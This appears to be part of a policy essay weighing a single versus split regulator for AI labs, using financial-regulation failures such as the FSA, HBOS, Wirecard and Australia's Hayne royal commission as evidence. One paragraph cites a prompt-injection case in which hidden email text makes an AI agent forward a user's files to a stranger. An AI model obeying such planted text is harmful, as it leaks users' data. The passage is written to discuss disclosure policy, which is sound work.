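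The agency's head has much less reason to keep staff on inspections. Out of 100 heads in this position, about 92 would have had no accident even without inspections, and about four would have had one despite them. Inspections would prevent an accident for only the remaining four, who would never know it. If someone initially thought yearly risks of 1% and 2% were equally likely, four years without an accident would raise their estimate of the chance that the risk was 1% from 50% to only 51%. By contrast, the 200 extra closed cases would appear in the agency's figures every month.

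A regulator's safety team can lose staff without anyone deciding to neglect safety. Suppose a newspaper reports a backlog of complaints, and the head of the regulator lends five safety examiners to the consumer team for three months. Even with no safety inspections, the chance of avoiding an accident in that time is about 99.5%. Nothing goes wrong, the backlog shrinks, and the examiners stay with the consumer team.

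Any accident may also come too late to affect the person responsible. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that a danger can stay hidden for years, until the manager who ignored it has moved on. It cites Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied industrial accidents, who observed that organisations seldom punish managers for failing to put safety first, even after an accident.

Better measurement would help. The regulator could report near misses, security faults that labs had fixed, and results from tests of dangerous capabilities. AI examiners would have more to report than they would at the invented accident rate, because labs have already had smaller incidents, such as the Medicare intrusion in Australia. But the examiners could then face a version of the teachers' problem, because if the head praised them for the number of faults they found, they would have a reason to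 look for ones that were easy to find.

After a disaster, staff might instead move from consumer cases to safety cases. Legislators would hold hearings on the accident, and the agency head's reputation would depend on preventing another. Consumer cases would still be as easy to count, but few people would ask about them. *Discretionary Authority and Prioritizing in Government Agencies* (Schinkel, Tóth and Tuinstra, 2014) models an agency head who cares about the agency's public image as well as its benefits to society, and who can use part of the budget to influence which cases staff take up. Safety cases would now attract the most attention, and parents whom a lab had charged for a "free" tutoring service might wait a year for a reply to their complaint.

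The extra safety work might not be useful. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that officials who fear bad headlines or personal blame tend to interpret rules broadly and demand more than the law requires. An examiner might ask labs for hundreds of pages of documents mainly to have them on file in case something goes wrong. Crowding out can therefore hurt either objective, though many critics think the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's single financial regulator, neglected prudential work before the 2008 crisis.

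Giving safety its own agency would stop the head of a combined regulator from moving safety examiners to conduct work. However, the finance ministry might well cut the safety agency's budget, because the conduct agency could show thousands of closed cases and the safety agency could show mainly the absence of incidents. Legislators would usually see such a cut, whereas the head of a combined agency can reassign 20 people in an email.

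### When one objective harms the other

Suppose a bank must hold $8 billion in capital and has $8.5 billion. Conduct supervisors find that it owes customers $1 billion for funds it mis-sold. If the bank paid at once, it would fall $500 million below the minimum, and news of the shortfall might frighten depositors into withdrawing their savings. Repaying the customers immediately could therefore cause the bank to fail, which would harm its depositors.

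Neither extra staff nor better performance measures would remove this conflict. *Structural versus Allocative Inefficiency Across Organizational Settings* (2026) makes the general point that an organisation's objectives can conflict even when its incentives are well designed. The supervisors could let the bank pay in instalments or give it time to raise capital, but then the customers would have to wait.

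This particular conflict mostly disappears when the firm is an AI lab, because a safety regulator would have no general duty to keep a lab in business. It would still want warning of a very large fine, because a lab short of money might dismiss its security staff, and if the lab closed, somebody would have to guard the model weights. These risks are a reason to consult the safety regulator about the fine, but they would rarely justify cancelling it.

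Monitoring users for misuse creates a more serious conflict. A lab that wants to catch someone seeking help with a biological weapon has to examine conversations, many of which contain medical worries or business secrets. The lab can avoid some of the conflict by having software scan the conversations, letting staff read only those it flags, and soon deleting the rest. But a careful attacker might spread harmless-looking questions over six months and several accounts. To connect them, the lab would have to keep records about many innocent people for at least that long. A safety regulator might reasonably ask the lab to keep records for a year, while a privacy regulator asked it to delete them after 30 days.

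Safety and conduct objectives can conflict over when to disclose a weakness in a model. Suppose a researcher finds that hidden text in an email can make an AI agent forward its user's files to a stranger. Publishing the method immediately would help attackers, but keeping quiet would leave customers exposed without knowing it. The lab could tell customers to turn off email access while it fixes the fault, then publish the details. That would largely serve both objectives. The conflict remains if no fix exists, or if any warning specific enough to be useful would also help attackers.

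A lab can often restrict access to a powerful model and still treat people fairly. For example, it might offer a model that is very good at finding software flaws only to organisations it has vetted. If a small hospital can apply on the same terms as a large bank and appeal against a refusal, the restriction is not unfair simply because some people can't use the model. If the lab admits only its biggest customers and calls this a safety measure, both regulators should want to see its reasons. Safety and fairness still conflict when nobody can reliably distinguish legitimate users from dangerous ones, because any rule strict enough to stop the attackers will also exclude people who have done nothing wrong.

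A regulator deciding whether to delay an AI release has to weigh the harm the delay might prevent against the benefits it would hold up. This is mostly not a conflict between safety and conduct. The closest parallel in Biber's article is the Food and Drug Administration, which has to keep unsafe drugs off the market and also give patients prompt access to good ones. Similarly, a three-month delay to an AI model might prevent an attack but hold up useful medical research. The lost research matters a great deal, but it isn't a failure to treat customers fairly or lawfully. Moving privacy and consumer protection to another agency would therefore leave the safety regulator with the same decision about when to allow a release.

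A split might even lead to worse decisions about releasing models. The public would blame a safety regulator for an attack that followed its approval of a model, but few people would blame it for research that never happened because it withheld approval. If the law required it to consider only safety, it would have little reason to count the benefits of release. Some of those benefits would improve safety, since a new model might find and repair software flaws that criminals could otherwise use. A legislature could address this by requiring the regulator to consider the benefits lost through delay, whether or not it also handled conduct.

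### Who settles the trade-off?

Splitting oversight between two regulators doesn't remove a direct conflict between objectives. If a safety regulator ordered a lab to keep conversations for a year and a conduct regulator ordered it to delete them after 30 days, the lab couldn't obey both. The agencies would have to negotiate, or a court or, as in Michael Taylor's plan, a minister would have to decide.

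Biber sees the same difficulty in public land management. Congress could create separate agencies for logging, mining, grazing and recreation, but they would all want to use the same valleys. Either they would spend much of their time coordinating, or Congress would need another agency to settle their disputes. That agency would have all the conflicting goals the split was meant to separate. A coordinator for AI regulators with the power to settle arguments about privacy and misuse would be in much the same position.

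A single regulator could decide more quickly which records the lab must keep. Its head could hear from both teams, order the lab to keep a limited set for six months, and take responsibility for the choice. If the rule later exposed private conversations or let an attacker escape, legislators would know whom to question. With two regulators, each could blame the other for insisting on its part of the compromise.

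*Clarity or collaboration* (2017), a formal model of how governments assign tasks to agencies, gives this reply some theoretical support. In the model, combining missions makes an agency's priorities less clear, which harms its work, but one agency can still do better than two if the tasks need coordination. Coordination also becomes more important when unclear priorities do more damage, so a split may do the most harm in the cases where it seems most justified.

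However, the head of a single regulator might settle the dispute quickly in a private meeting and announce only the six-month rule. Nobody outside would learn that the privacy team had wanted 30 days, or why it lost. Two agencies are more likely to leave a record of their disagreement, especially if the law requires them to put it in writing. A single regulator is therefore more accountable only if it has to publish its reasons and the objections it rejected.

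Some arrangements fall between a merger and a complete split. Biber describes agencies that comment on one another's decisions and others that can block them. The Fish and Wildlife Service, for instance, reviews other federal agencies' plans for harm to endangered species. A privacy regulator could have a similar right to review the safety regulator's rules on monitoring. A right to comment would cause little disruption but might achieve little. A veto would protect privacy more, but it would also lead to delay and lawsuits.

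Crowding out is easier to fix with a change of structure, though the change needn't be a second agency. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that employers can use restrictions instead of rewards when performance is hard to measure. A legislature could require a single regulator to keep a minimum number of safety examiners and forbid its head to move them to other work. But *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* warns that separating missions inside an organisation can also cause coordination failures. The complaints team would still need to tell the protected examiners if dozens of users reported the same strange behaviour in a model.

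## How have single regulators with both mandates performed?

Before the 2008 financial crisis, Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) used the same team to check whether a large bank was sound and whether it treated its customers fairly. It had no examiners reserved for prudential work. Several of those banks then failed, and official inquiries into the FSA's minutes, staffing and priorities produced the fullest record available for any regulator with both mandates.

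The government created the FSA in 1997 to replace the many regulators that Michael Taylor had complained about. The failures of Barings and the Bank of Credit and Commerce International had also damaged the Bank of England's reputation as a supervisor, and the FSA took over banking supervision from it in 1998. By law the FSA had four objectives: to maintain confidence in the financial system, promote public understanding of it, protect consumers and reduce financial crime. Parliament didn't add a financial stability objective until 2010. The FSA noted in *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) that its remit ran from the largest banks to some 25,000 financial intermediaries.

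### Northern Rock

Northern Rock was the fifth-largest mortgage lender in Britain. According to a US embassy cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*, it had funded its growth mainly with short-term loans from other banks rather than savers' deposits. That lending dried up in August 2007. Northern Rock asked the Bank of England for emergency loans, savers queued to withdraw their money, and the government nationalised the bank in February 2008.

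The FSA's internal auditors then reviewed two and a half years of its supervision of Northern Rock. *FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms* reports that they found too few people had worked on the bank and senior managers had paid little attention. Staff had also kept no record of some key meetings. *FSA Weak Report on Northern Rock* (2008) reports that supervisors had not pressed the bank hard enough about what would happen to its business model if markets changed. About eighteen months before the run, an FSA panel had decided that the bank needed only the lightest supervision. The panel lengthened the gap between major reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*.

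Most of these failures were due to bad management, and a purely prudential regulator could have made the same mistakes. The combined mandate may have contributed to the shortage of staff, but it doesn't explain why nobody wrote up the meetings. Better supervision might not have saved the bank. Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, called the work unacceptable but said it was "impossible to judge" whether doing it properly would have changed the outcome (Langton, 2008, *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*).

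### HBOS and the missing agenda items

HBOS is better evidence that the combined mandate did harm. Halifax and the Bank of Scotland merged in 2001 to form HBOS, which was Britain's largest mortgage lender for most of the following years. It also lent heavily against commercial property and relied on financial markets for much of its funding. On 1 October 2008 it needed emergency loans from the Bank of England.

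Seven years later, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which had replaced the FSA, published their joint inquiry, *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015). It places ultimate responsibility on the bank's board, but also criticises the FSA for failing to appreciate the bank's risks and intervene in time. To show what the FSA had focused on, the FCA and PRA counted the items that reached the FSA's board between January 2006 and July 2007.

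| Business before the FSA's board | Items | Items about prudential issues |
|---|---|---|
| Major topics discussed | 61 | 1 |
| Items in the chief executive's reports | 110 | 1 |
| Items in the retail managing director's reports | 229 | 5 |

That makes seven items out of 400. Of the managing director's five, three concerned European regulation and two concerned rival bids for a Dutch bank, so none was about whether a British bank had lent recklessly. The managing director, Clive Briault, had defended the single regulator against Taylor in 1999.

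A count of agenda items would be hard to slant this far, though the FCA and PRA might be expected to favour the split that created them. The FSA had reached a similar view while it still had both mandates. Its *Turner Review* (2009), by its new chairman Adair Turner, said that with hindsight the balance in banking looked "biased" towards conduct.

Much of the conduct work came from a programme called Treating Customers Fairly. The FSA launched it in 2003 after a series of scandals, including the mis-selling of pensions, and gave firms until the end of 2008 to show that they treated customers fairly at every stage of a product's life. Banks produced large amounts of paperwork to prove it, and the same supervisors who were responsible for the banks' soundness had to read it and visit the banks to check it.

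HBOS's supervisors noticed several of the dangers early, including the bank's property lending and its dependence on market funding. In 2004 the FSA commissioned an outside review of how the bank managed risk. The supervisors then eased the pressure as other priorities arose and the bank appeared to improve. This looks very much like the crowding out that the theory of multiple tasks predicts.

But the FSA did not always put conduct first. Turner notes that between 2002 and 2004 the FSA greatly strengthened its prudential supervision of insurers, which left them better prepared for the crisis. Equitable Life, one of Britain's oldest insurers, had closed to new customers in 2000 because it couldn't afford the guarantees it had given. The FSA seems to have focused on whatever had recently gone wrong, and before 2007 that was rarely a bank's solvency.

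### Politics, staffing and shared responsibility

In 2006 and 2007, many of the FSA's prudential specialists were busy checking the mathematical models that banks wanted to use under Basel II, a new set of international rules on capital. EU law required this work, so a separate prudential regulator would have had to do it too. The FCA and PRA concluded that the work did little to make HBOS or any other major bank safer in the crisis, and Turner thought it had drawn attention away from the risk of banks running out of cash.

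Ministers also wanted gentle regulation. In 2005 Gordon Brown, then the finance minister, promised "not just a light touch but a limited touch", and the law required the FSA to consider Britain's competitiveness. The FCA and PRA thought it very unlikely that the FSA's leaders would have proposed tougher capital rules or limits on a bank's growth before the summer of 2007. If they had, the industry would have accused them of damaging London. James Crosby, the chief executive of HBOS, sat on the FSA's board for part of the period, though the inquiry found no evidence that he had used the position to influence the bank's supervision.

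The FSA was also short of staff. In August 2007 it had six supervisors for the Royal Bank of Scotland, which was then bidding for much of a Dutch rival in a takeover that would help ruin it. But more staff alone might not have been enough. Turner compared the FSA with American regulators, one of which kept more than 30 examiners on site at a bank of Citibank's size. He found that the American system had been no better at preventing failures.

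Dividing responsibility created another weakness. The Bank of England was responsible for the stability of the whole system but had few tools to protect it. The FSA had the tools but looked mainly at individual firms, and the Treasury controlled public money. The Treasury later admitted that none of the three had covered the connection between a single bank's problems and the system's. According to *The nationalisation of Northern Rock*, a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, the three institutions had known since 2004 that they weren't ready to handle a failing bank but had not made closing the gaps a priority.

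This evidence suggests that the combined mandate made British bank supervision worse but was not the main reason the banks failed. A separate prudential regulator would have had far more time to examine HBOS's funding and might have slowed the bank's growth. But it would still have faced the same ministers, weak international standards and confidence that serious banking crises were over.

### Payment protection insurance

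If the FSA neglected soundness because it was busy with conduct, it should have done well on conduct. Payment protection insurance was supposed to cover a borrower's repayments after illness or job loss. Lenders sold it alongside loans and credit cards, often to people who could never have claimed on it, and some customers didn't know they had bought it. British firms sold as many as 64 million policies, mostly between 1990 and 2010.

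The FSA began regulating insurance sales only in January 2005, so it isn't to blame for policies sold before then. That September, the charity Citizens Advice made a formal complaint to the competition authorities, which gave the FSA early warning. The FSA investigated the market and fined several firms, and the insurance was on its risk committee's agenda in July 2007. But the FSA waited until 2010 to issue the rules that led to mass compensation. The banks challenged those rules in court and lost. They paid customers more than £38 billion, over half of it from Lloyds, which had taken over HBOS.

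The FSA therefore failed at conduct regulation in the same years that conduct dominated its board meetings. One likely reason is that it relied on banks' managers both to control risks and to show that their sales were fair, and in both cases did too little testing of its own. Two separate regulators with the same trust in management would probably have made the same mistakes.

A separate conduct regulator might still have forced the banks to pay sooner, since it would not have had to deal with the banking crisis that began in 2007. Another public body also helped. In 2009 the Competition Commission, which investigated markets that served customers badly, decided to ban lenders from selling the insurance at the same time as a loan. It did not need to wait for the FSA.

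### BaFin and Wirecard

The worst failure of BaFin, Germany's integrated supervisor, involved Wirecard, an electronic payments processor that it mostly did not supervise. Wirecard was one of the 30 companies in Germany's main share index. According to Commercial Payments International's *ESMA find loopholes in German supervision of Wirecard's financial reporting*, it emerged in June 2020 that €1.9 billion was missing from the company's accounts. Wirecard said the money probably didn't exist and filed for insolvency within days.

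BaFin had earlier acted against Wirecard's critics. When the Financial Times reported suspected accounting fraud at the company in early 2019, the share price dropped. BaFin responded with a two-month ban on new short positions, which are bets that a share price will fall. In April it filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists and several investors, alleging market manipulation. Prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists after Wirecard collapsed.

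BaFin said its ban on short selling Wirecard shares was needed to protect confidence in the German market. This could be a mandate conflict, in which a supervisor's concern for stability led it to discourage the people who were telling investors the truth. But regulators without a prudential mandate do similar things. The US securities regulator banned short selling in hundreds of financial companies in September 2008, and its EU counterpart, ESMA, approved BaFin's ban. A separate German conduct regulator might well have imposed it too.

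The bigger fault was in how Germany checked the accounts of listed companies. The Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), a private body, examined them first. BaFin could take over if a company refused to cooperate or BaFin had serious doubts about FREP's work. In February 2019, BaFin asked FREP to look into Wirecard, and FREP had not finished when the company collapsed sixteen months later.

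ESMA's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) criticised both FREP and BaFin. AML Intelligence (2020) reported that FREP had been slow, had documented its work poorly and had not properly assessed whistleblowers' claims. According to EU Reporter's version of ESMA's announcement, strict confidentiality rules may have kept the two bodies from sharing what they knew. Most of these problems come from dividing a job between two organisations.

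ESMA also found problems within BaFin. It doubted BaFin's independence from the finance ministry and its controls on conflicts of interest, and found that the relevant teams had coordinated poorly and exchanged information inefficiently. The merger alone had not made these teams work together well. The review covered only the enforcement of accounting rules in this one case, and the German MEP Giegold (2020) criticised that narrow scope in *ESMA report on Wirecard reveals deficits at BaFin*.

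Another problem was that BaFin supervised Wirecard's banking subsidiary but treated the parent as a technology company, so it never used its banking powers to examine the whole group. Splitting BaFin into a prudential and a conduct regulator would not have fixed this, and it would have added another organisation to a case that already involved too many. Germany instead made BaFin solely responsible for checking listed companies' accounts from 2022.

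The American proposals to have independent organisations test AI models carry some of the same risk. If the tester were slow or too trusting, the regulator would need the power and staff to examine the model directly, without first proving that the tester had failed.

### Singapore's better record

The Monetary Authority of Singapore is both the country's central bank and its integrated supervisor. The IMF's *Singapore* (2013) ranked the country's financial regulation and supervision "among the best globally" and praised the Authority's experienced staff and very high compliance with international standards for supervising banks. The IMF's *Singapore* (2019) again called the oversight strong, but recommended more staff for the unit that prepares for failing firms and for the oversight of electronic payments.

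Singapore's example shows that an integrated supervisor can reach a high standard, though integration may not be the reason. The country is small, and its government is rich and well organised. Its supervisor is also the central bank, so it avoids the division of responsibility that hurt Britain in 2007.

Favourable reviews can be misleading, too. In April 2007 Britain's National Audit Office called the FSA highly regarded and said other regulators increasingly saw its approach as a model. Five months later, savers were queuing outside Northern Rock. The IMF's assessments also mainly cover financial stability, so they give less information about how firms treat customers. After Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, thousands of ordinary investors in Singapore lost money on complicated notes linked to it. The Monetary Authority found faults in how firms had sold such notes and temporarily banned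 ten of the firms from selling similar products.

### South Korea's abandoned split

South Korea came close to breaking up its integrated system in 2025. Its Financial Services Commission makes policy and rules, while the Financial Supervisory Service examines firms for both soundness and conduct. After several mis-selling scandals, reformers worried that regulators were neglecting their consumer protection mandate. In one scandal, banks sold products tied to Hong Kong shares to many older customers, who lost heavily.

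On 7 September 2025 the government and the ruling party announced a plan to abolish the Commission and move its policy work to the finance ministry. A new commission would handle supervision, and the Service's consumer protection bureau would become a separate agency, according to Asia Business Daily's *Financial Services Commission to Be Dissolved After 17 Years*. The Service's staff protested against the plan. Their jobs and status were at stake, but they also knew better than most people how closely supervision and consumer protection were connected.

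The plan lasted less than three weeks. Bloomingbit reported that an opposition lawmaker who chaired the relevant committee refused to move the bill forward, complaining that the ruling party had never asked for cooperation. On 25 September the government dropped the financial changes from a larger bill on reorganising ministries. Lee (2025), in *South Korea drops financial regulator overhaul plan amid political opposition*, describes this as an attempt to speed the larger bill through parliament and avoid a long standoff. The ruling party left open whether it would try again.

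Nobody had shown whether the split was a good idea. Parliamentary convenience helped decide the matter, much as Taylor says it did in Britain in 1997. Both Korean bodies were still in place in October 2026, according to *FSC's relocation to Sejong stirs unease across financial industry* (Lee, 2026). The Commission plans to move from Seoul to Sejong in the second half of 2027, and the government is still considering where the Service should go. Financial firms worry that the move will slow decisions in an emergency. South Korea could therefore end up with its rule-makers and examiners in different cities, with soundness and conduct still overseen together.

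### Correcting the balance inside one agency

Four days after the plan was withdrawn, the heads of the two Korean bodies promised to overhaul their organisations to strengthen consumer protection (FSC, 2025). The FSA, while it still had both mandates, had tried a similar internal reform to strengthen prudential supervision. In December 2007 its executives discussed whether prudential work should come first. The following spring they began a programme that set a minimum number of supervisors for each major bank and added 280 staff. The team supervising the Royal Bank of Scotland eventually grew from six people to 23.

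Turner wanted the FSA to go further and consider reorganising itself so that conduct work could not crowd out prudential work again, but he also saw good reasons to keep the two together. A lender that pushes large mortgages on people who can't afford them harms those customers and endangers itself, and a single supervisor is more likely to notice both. In April 2012 the FSA divided its supervisors into prudential and conduct groups, but only to prepare for the two agencies that replaced it a year later.

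A single regulator can correct the balance between its two mandates, but the FSA did so only after the first run on a British bank in more than a century. Nobody knows whether it would have kept its larger prudential teams through another ten quiet years. A split would probably have helped most in quiet years, because a prudential regulator's board could hardly have gone eighteen months discussing only one major topic related to whether banks were sound.

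But it could have spent those months on Basel II. An AI safety regulator might similarly fill its meetings with the safety frameworks that labs must publish, which are easy to collect and compare, and have too few people left to test the models.

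## How have separate prudential and conduct regulators performed?

Australia has used twin peaks since July 1998, longer than any other country. The design came from the Wallis Inquiry, a government review of the financial system in 1996 and 1997. According to *Final Report* (Hayne, 2019), the inquiry proposed merging the prudential work of several agencies into one body, which became the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA). A second body, which became the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), would protect consumers and police market conduct. The central bank governor would chair a council to coordinate them, but the council would have no powers of its own.

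The Wallis Inquiry thought that an agency with both mandates tends to put soundness first and neglect consumers. Britain's FSA soon neglected soundness instead, putting consumers first. Either kind of neglect supports a split only if specialist regulators do the work better.

### Why countries chose the model

Wallis was mostly a response to a changing industry, but several later adopters were reacting to a failure. Britain replaced the FSA with the PRA and FCA in 2013 because of the banking crisis. South Africa's banks had stayed sound through the crisis, but its Treasury proposed twin peaks in 2011 because it was worried about future stability and about high and confusing charges. In April 2018 the country opened a prudential authority inside its central bank and a separate conduct authority.

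Jamaica's plan to separate prudential and conduct supervision followed a theft from clients of a brokerage, Stocks and Securities Ltd. In January 2023 the firm told regulators that someone had stolen almost $20 million, including about $13 million from the sprinter Usain Bolt. Jamaica divides supervision by type of firm, and the regulator for firms other than banks allegedly ignored governance problems at the brokerage, according to Margulies in *Financial regulators*. Under the plan, the central bank would supervise the soundness of all financial firms and the other regulator would concentrate on conduct.

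It isn't obvious that this would have protected Bolt's savings. A regulator that ignored warnings about a firm could do the same with a narrower mandate. Models adopted after a disaster also tend to look more effective than they are, because the next few years are usually calmer whatever the government does.

### Prudential specialists in the 2008 crisis

None of Australia's large banks failed in 2008. The IMF's *Australia Financial Sector Assessment Program Technical Note* (2019) takes the rarity of Australian bank failures as a sign of strong prudential supervision, helped by sound management. But large failures were also rare before APRA existed. Some smaller institutions failed in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and the authorities dealt with them without much disruption.

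The government also helped the banks a great deal. The banks depended heavily on wholesale funding, meaning money borrowed from financial markets rather than savers, which had dried up for Northern Rock. In October 2008 the government guaranteed deposits of up to A$1 million and offered a separate guarantee for larger deposits and wholesale borrowing. The authorities also helped arrange a private takeover of a weaker bank. Meanwhile, the central bank cut interest rates from 7.25% to 3%, and China kept buying Australian minerals. APRA probably deserves some of the credit, but these other factors make it hard to tell how much. It had also failed to prevent the collapse of HIH, a large insurer, in 2001.

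The Netherlands had the same structure and a much worse crisis. De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the central bank, supervises soundness, and the Netherlands Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM) supervises conduct. In September 2007 DNB and the finance minister allowed a consortium to buy ABN AMRO, one of the largest Dutch banks. The buyers included the Royal Bank of Scotland and Fortis, a Belgian-Dutch bank, and the purchase left Fortis badly overstretched. A year later the Dutch state paid €16.8 billion to nationalise Fortis's Dutch businesses, including its share of ABN AMRO.

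An inquiry committee of the Dutch parliament's lower house found that the decision had severely harmed the economy and taxpayers, and that the minister and DNB could and should have decided differently. It also judged DNB's supervision of Fortis and ABN AMRO inadequate, "despite major efforts".

Both kinds of supervisor therefore failed to stop the same takeover. The FSA, which was responsible for both prudential and conduct regulation, had assigned only a small team to the Royal Bank of Scotland. DNB could leave sales practices to the AFM but still approved a purchase that helped ruin one of the banks it supervised, which shows that a prudential regulator can misjudge a risk even without conduct work to distract it.

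Britain's experience since 2013 is harder to interpret. No large British bank has collapsed under the PRA, but international rules now require banks to hold much more capital, and a single regulator would have had to apply those rules as well.

### Misconduct under a specialist

In December 2017 the Australian government appointed Kenneth Hayne, a retired judge of the country's highest court, to lead a royal commission into misconduct in banking, superannuation (retirement savings) and other financial services. Firms had charged customers for financial advice they never received. National Australia Bank, one of the four largest banks, would probably have to repay more than A$100 million. Firms had also sold borrowers "add-on" insurance that they could never have claimed on.

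That was essentially the same abuse as payment protection insurance in Britain, even though Australia had a conduct specialist and Britain did not.

In Australia, weak enforcement was a bigger problem than the laws themselves. The Hayne royal commission into financial misconduct found that almost all the conduct breached existing standards and that the worst of it was already illegal, but that too often nobody enforced the law effectively. It blamed the culture of ASIC, the conduct regulator, whose starting point when it learned of misconduct seemed to be "How can this be resolved by agreement?"

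One of ASIC's tools was the enforceable undertaking, in which a firm promises to change its behaviour or compensate customers. Firms often acknowledged only that ASIC had "concerns", without admitting they had broken a particular law. Hayne warned that a firm might then see its promise as a cost of doing business. Since no court had ruled on the firm's conduct, other firms couldn't be sure it was illegal. Compensating customers might also cost the firm much less than it had gained.

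A separate conduct regulator can still be tempted to settle. ASIC, Australia's conduct regulator, had no duty to keep banks solvent, so a conflict with that duty can't explain why it was cautious about taking them to court. A more likely explanation is that a settlement is quick and certain, while a trial takes years and the regulator might lose. A conduct regulator for AI would face the same choice if a lab offered to change how its chatbot treats teenagers in return for closing the case.

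In February 2019, the month that Hayne's report came out, the IMF published a favourable assessment of Australian supervision. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Review* (2019) notes that Australia complied closely with international principles for supervising banks. The two verdicts are compatible because the IMF was mainly judging whether banks were safe, while Hayne was judging how they treated people. The IMF's assessment alone would therefore have given readers the impression that the system was working well.

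### Why Hayne kept two regulators

Hayne recommended keeping twin peaks after considering two ways to narrow ASIC's role. One was to give some of its work to the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, which enforces very similar consumer law in the rest of the economy. The other was to create a specialist agency to bring civil cases, with ASIC only investigating them.

Transferring consumer work would have disrupted the response to the scandals just after they became public. Hayne also accepted the Treasury's argument that moving work between agencies doesn't reduce it, and that experienced staff often leave during the move. The Treasury thought an agency could manage a wide remit with strong leadership and enough resources. Instead of creating a new agency for civil cases, Hayne recommended keeping ASIC's enforcement staff as separate as possible from the people who dealt with firms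 every day. Supervisors who know a firm well may explain away warning signs.

These are mainly arguments against reorganising existing agencies. They are weaker for AI, because most governments have not yet built a safety regulator and would have little to disrupt.

Another of Hayne's reasons does apply to AI. APRA preferred to persuade firms in private, partly because public criticism might frighten depositors. Its chair, Wayne Byres, told the commission that frequent enforcement cases would probably mean APRA was "a poor prudential supervisor", since it should ideally prevent such problems. Deterring misconduct, however, requires public punishment. An AI safety regulator might similarly want labs to report near misses candidly, and labs would be less willing to do so if every report might lead to a fine.

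In superannuation, the boundary between the regulators was in the wrong place, which made action against some misconduct unlikely. The trustee of a retirement fund promises to act in its members' best interests but usually doesn't promise them a particular sum, so soundness and fairness both depend heavily on how the trustee behaves. The law gave APRA most of the responsibility for enforcing trustees' duties and largely limited ASIC to checking what trustees disclosed. If a trustee harmed a member in a way that didn't involve disclosure, APRA was not inclined to act and ASIC usually lacked the power, so Hayne thought the prospect of regulatory action was "slight".

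APRA had rarely, if ever, gone to court over such duties before December 2018, when it sued people and companies connected with the wealth manager IOOF. The Federal Court dismissed the case in 2019.

Hayne proposed that both regulators enforce the same duties for different purposes. ASIC would act when a breach harmed members, and APRA could still act when it threatened the fund. Hayne also wanted them to share responsibility for a law that held senior bankers personally accountable, and to have a legal duty to cooperate. Parliament adopted much of this, and the two now jointly run an accountability regime that covers insurers and superannuation funds as well as banks.

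Some duties on AI labs would need similar treatment. Requiring labs to protect users' conversations from hackers serves privacy, but weak security could also expose a model's weights. If the law let only the safety regulator enforce that requirement, the regulator might give little attention to a leak of medical conversations because it posed no danger of catastrophe.

### A conduct regulator with too much to do

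ASIC has no prudential mandate over banks, but it regulates ordinary companies and financial markets as well as financial services. The Parliament of Australia's *The current regulatory system* describes ASIC's mandate as one of the broadest of any comparable regulator. By 2019 ASIC administered 11 pieces of legislation, and the main one, the Corporations Act, was almost three times as long as its 1981 predecessor. Crowding out can therefore happen within a conduct regulator too, for example if a wave of company frauds takes investigators away from consumer credit.

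In July 2024 a Senate committee chaired by Andrew Bragg, an opposition senator, concluded that ASIC had "comprehensively failed". In the Parliament of Australia's *Conclusions and recommendations*, the committee urged the government to consider splitting ASIC into a companies regulator and a financial conduct authority. APRA would have kept prudential supervision, so Australia would have had three main regulators for finance and companies instead of two.

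According to The Canberra Times, the committee found that ASIC investigated only about 1% of the thousands of misconduct reports it received each year. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many reports were duplicates, concerned matters outside ASIC's powers or contained too little evidence to pursue. In the Parliament of Australia's *Government Senators' additional comments*, Labor senators noted that people often mistake ASIC for a complaints-handling body, but agreed that it should respond better to people who report misconduct.

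The Labor senators, who belonged to the governing party, had a stronger objection to the proposed split, which was that the committee had given no model, timetable or process for dividing ASIC. Some witnesses had said that ASIC's wide remit spread it too thin, but others had said it helped enforcement. For instance, one agency can investigate a company director who both lies to investors and sells them an unsuitable product. The senators had only 24 hours to assess the draft report.

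Funding may matter as much as structure. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Resourcing and capabilities*, an academic told the committee that reliance on public funds encouraged ASIC to settle cases rather than go to court. The academic's evidence was partly second-hand, from an ASIC investigator, but former ASIC chair James Shipton also said that the funding arrangements limited its work. The Treasury's assurance that a broad remit is fine with adequate resources holds only if the regulator receives those resources.

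The government tabled its formal response on 27 August 2026, more than two years later (Australian Government, *Australian Securities and Investments Commission report*, 2026). ASIC was not split. The following month the Senate opened another inquiry, into banks' failures with offset accounts, which lower the interest on a mortgage according to how much the borrower has in savings. The inquiry will also examine whether ASIC imposes adequate consequences when consumers are harmed (Tchetchenian, *Senate launches inquiry into bank offset failures, ASIC flaws*, 2026).

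ASIC has moved some way from Hayne's view. In 2018, responding to his interim report, it accepted that it should begin by asking "Why not litigate?" By 2026 its chair, Joe Longo, was saying that "we cannot litigate our way out of every problem", according to Insurance Business' *ASIC sounds alarm on dwindling enforcement fund*. Longo has a point, since court cases deal with past conduct and ASIC oversees millions of companies and individuals, but an overloaded regulator would also say this.

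If the American FTC were the conduct regulator for frontier labs, it would probably have the same difficulty, because it polices most of the economy. Creating a separate safety regulator wouldn't give the FTC more people to investigate chatbots.

### London Capital & Finance

London Capital & Finance sold bonds that promised up to 8% a year, and said it would lend the money to small and medium-sized businesses. By the time it collapsed in January 2019, it had sold over £237 million of bonds to 11,625 people, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Consequences of Report Published into the FCA's Mishandling of the Regulation* (2021). Many of the buyers were ordinary savers.

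The Treasury had the retired judge Elizabeth Gloster investigate the FCA's work between April 2014 and January 2019, and she published her findings in *Report of the Independent Investigation into the Financial Conduct Authority’s Regulation* (2020). According to FX News Group's *FCA under fire for failures of LCF regulation*, she mainly concluded that the FCA had not supervised LCF in a way that allowed the regulator to fulfil its legal objectives. She also found that investors had been entitled to more protection.

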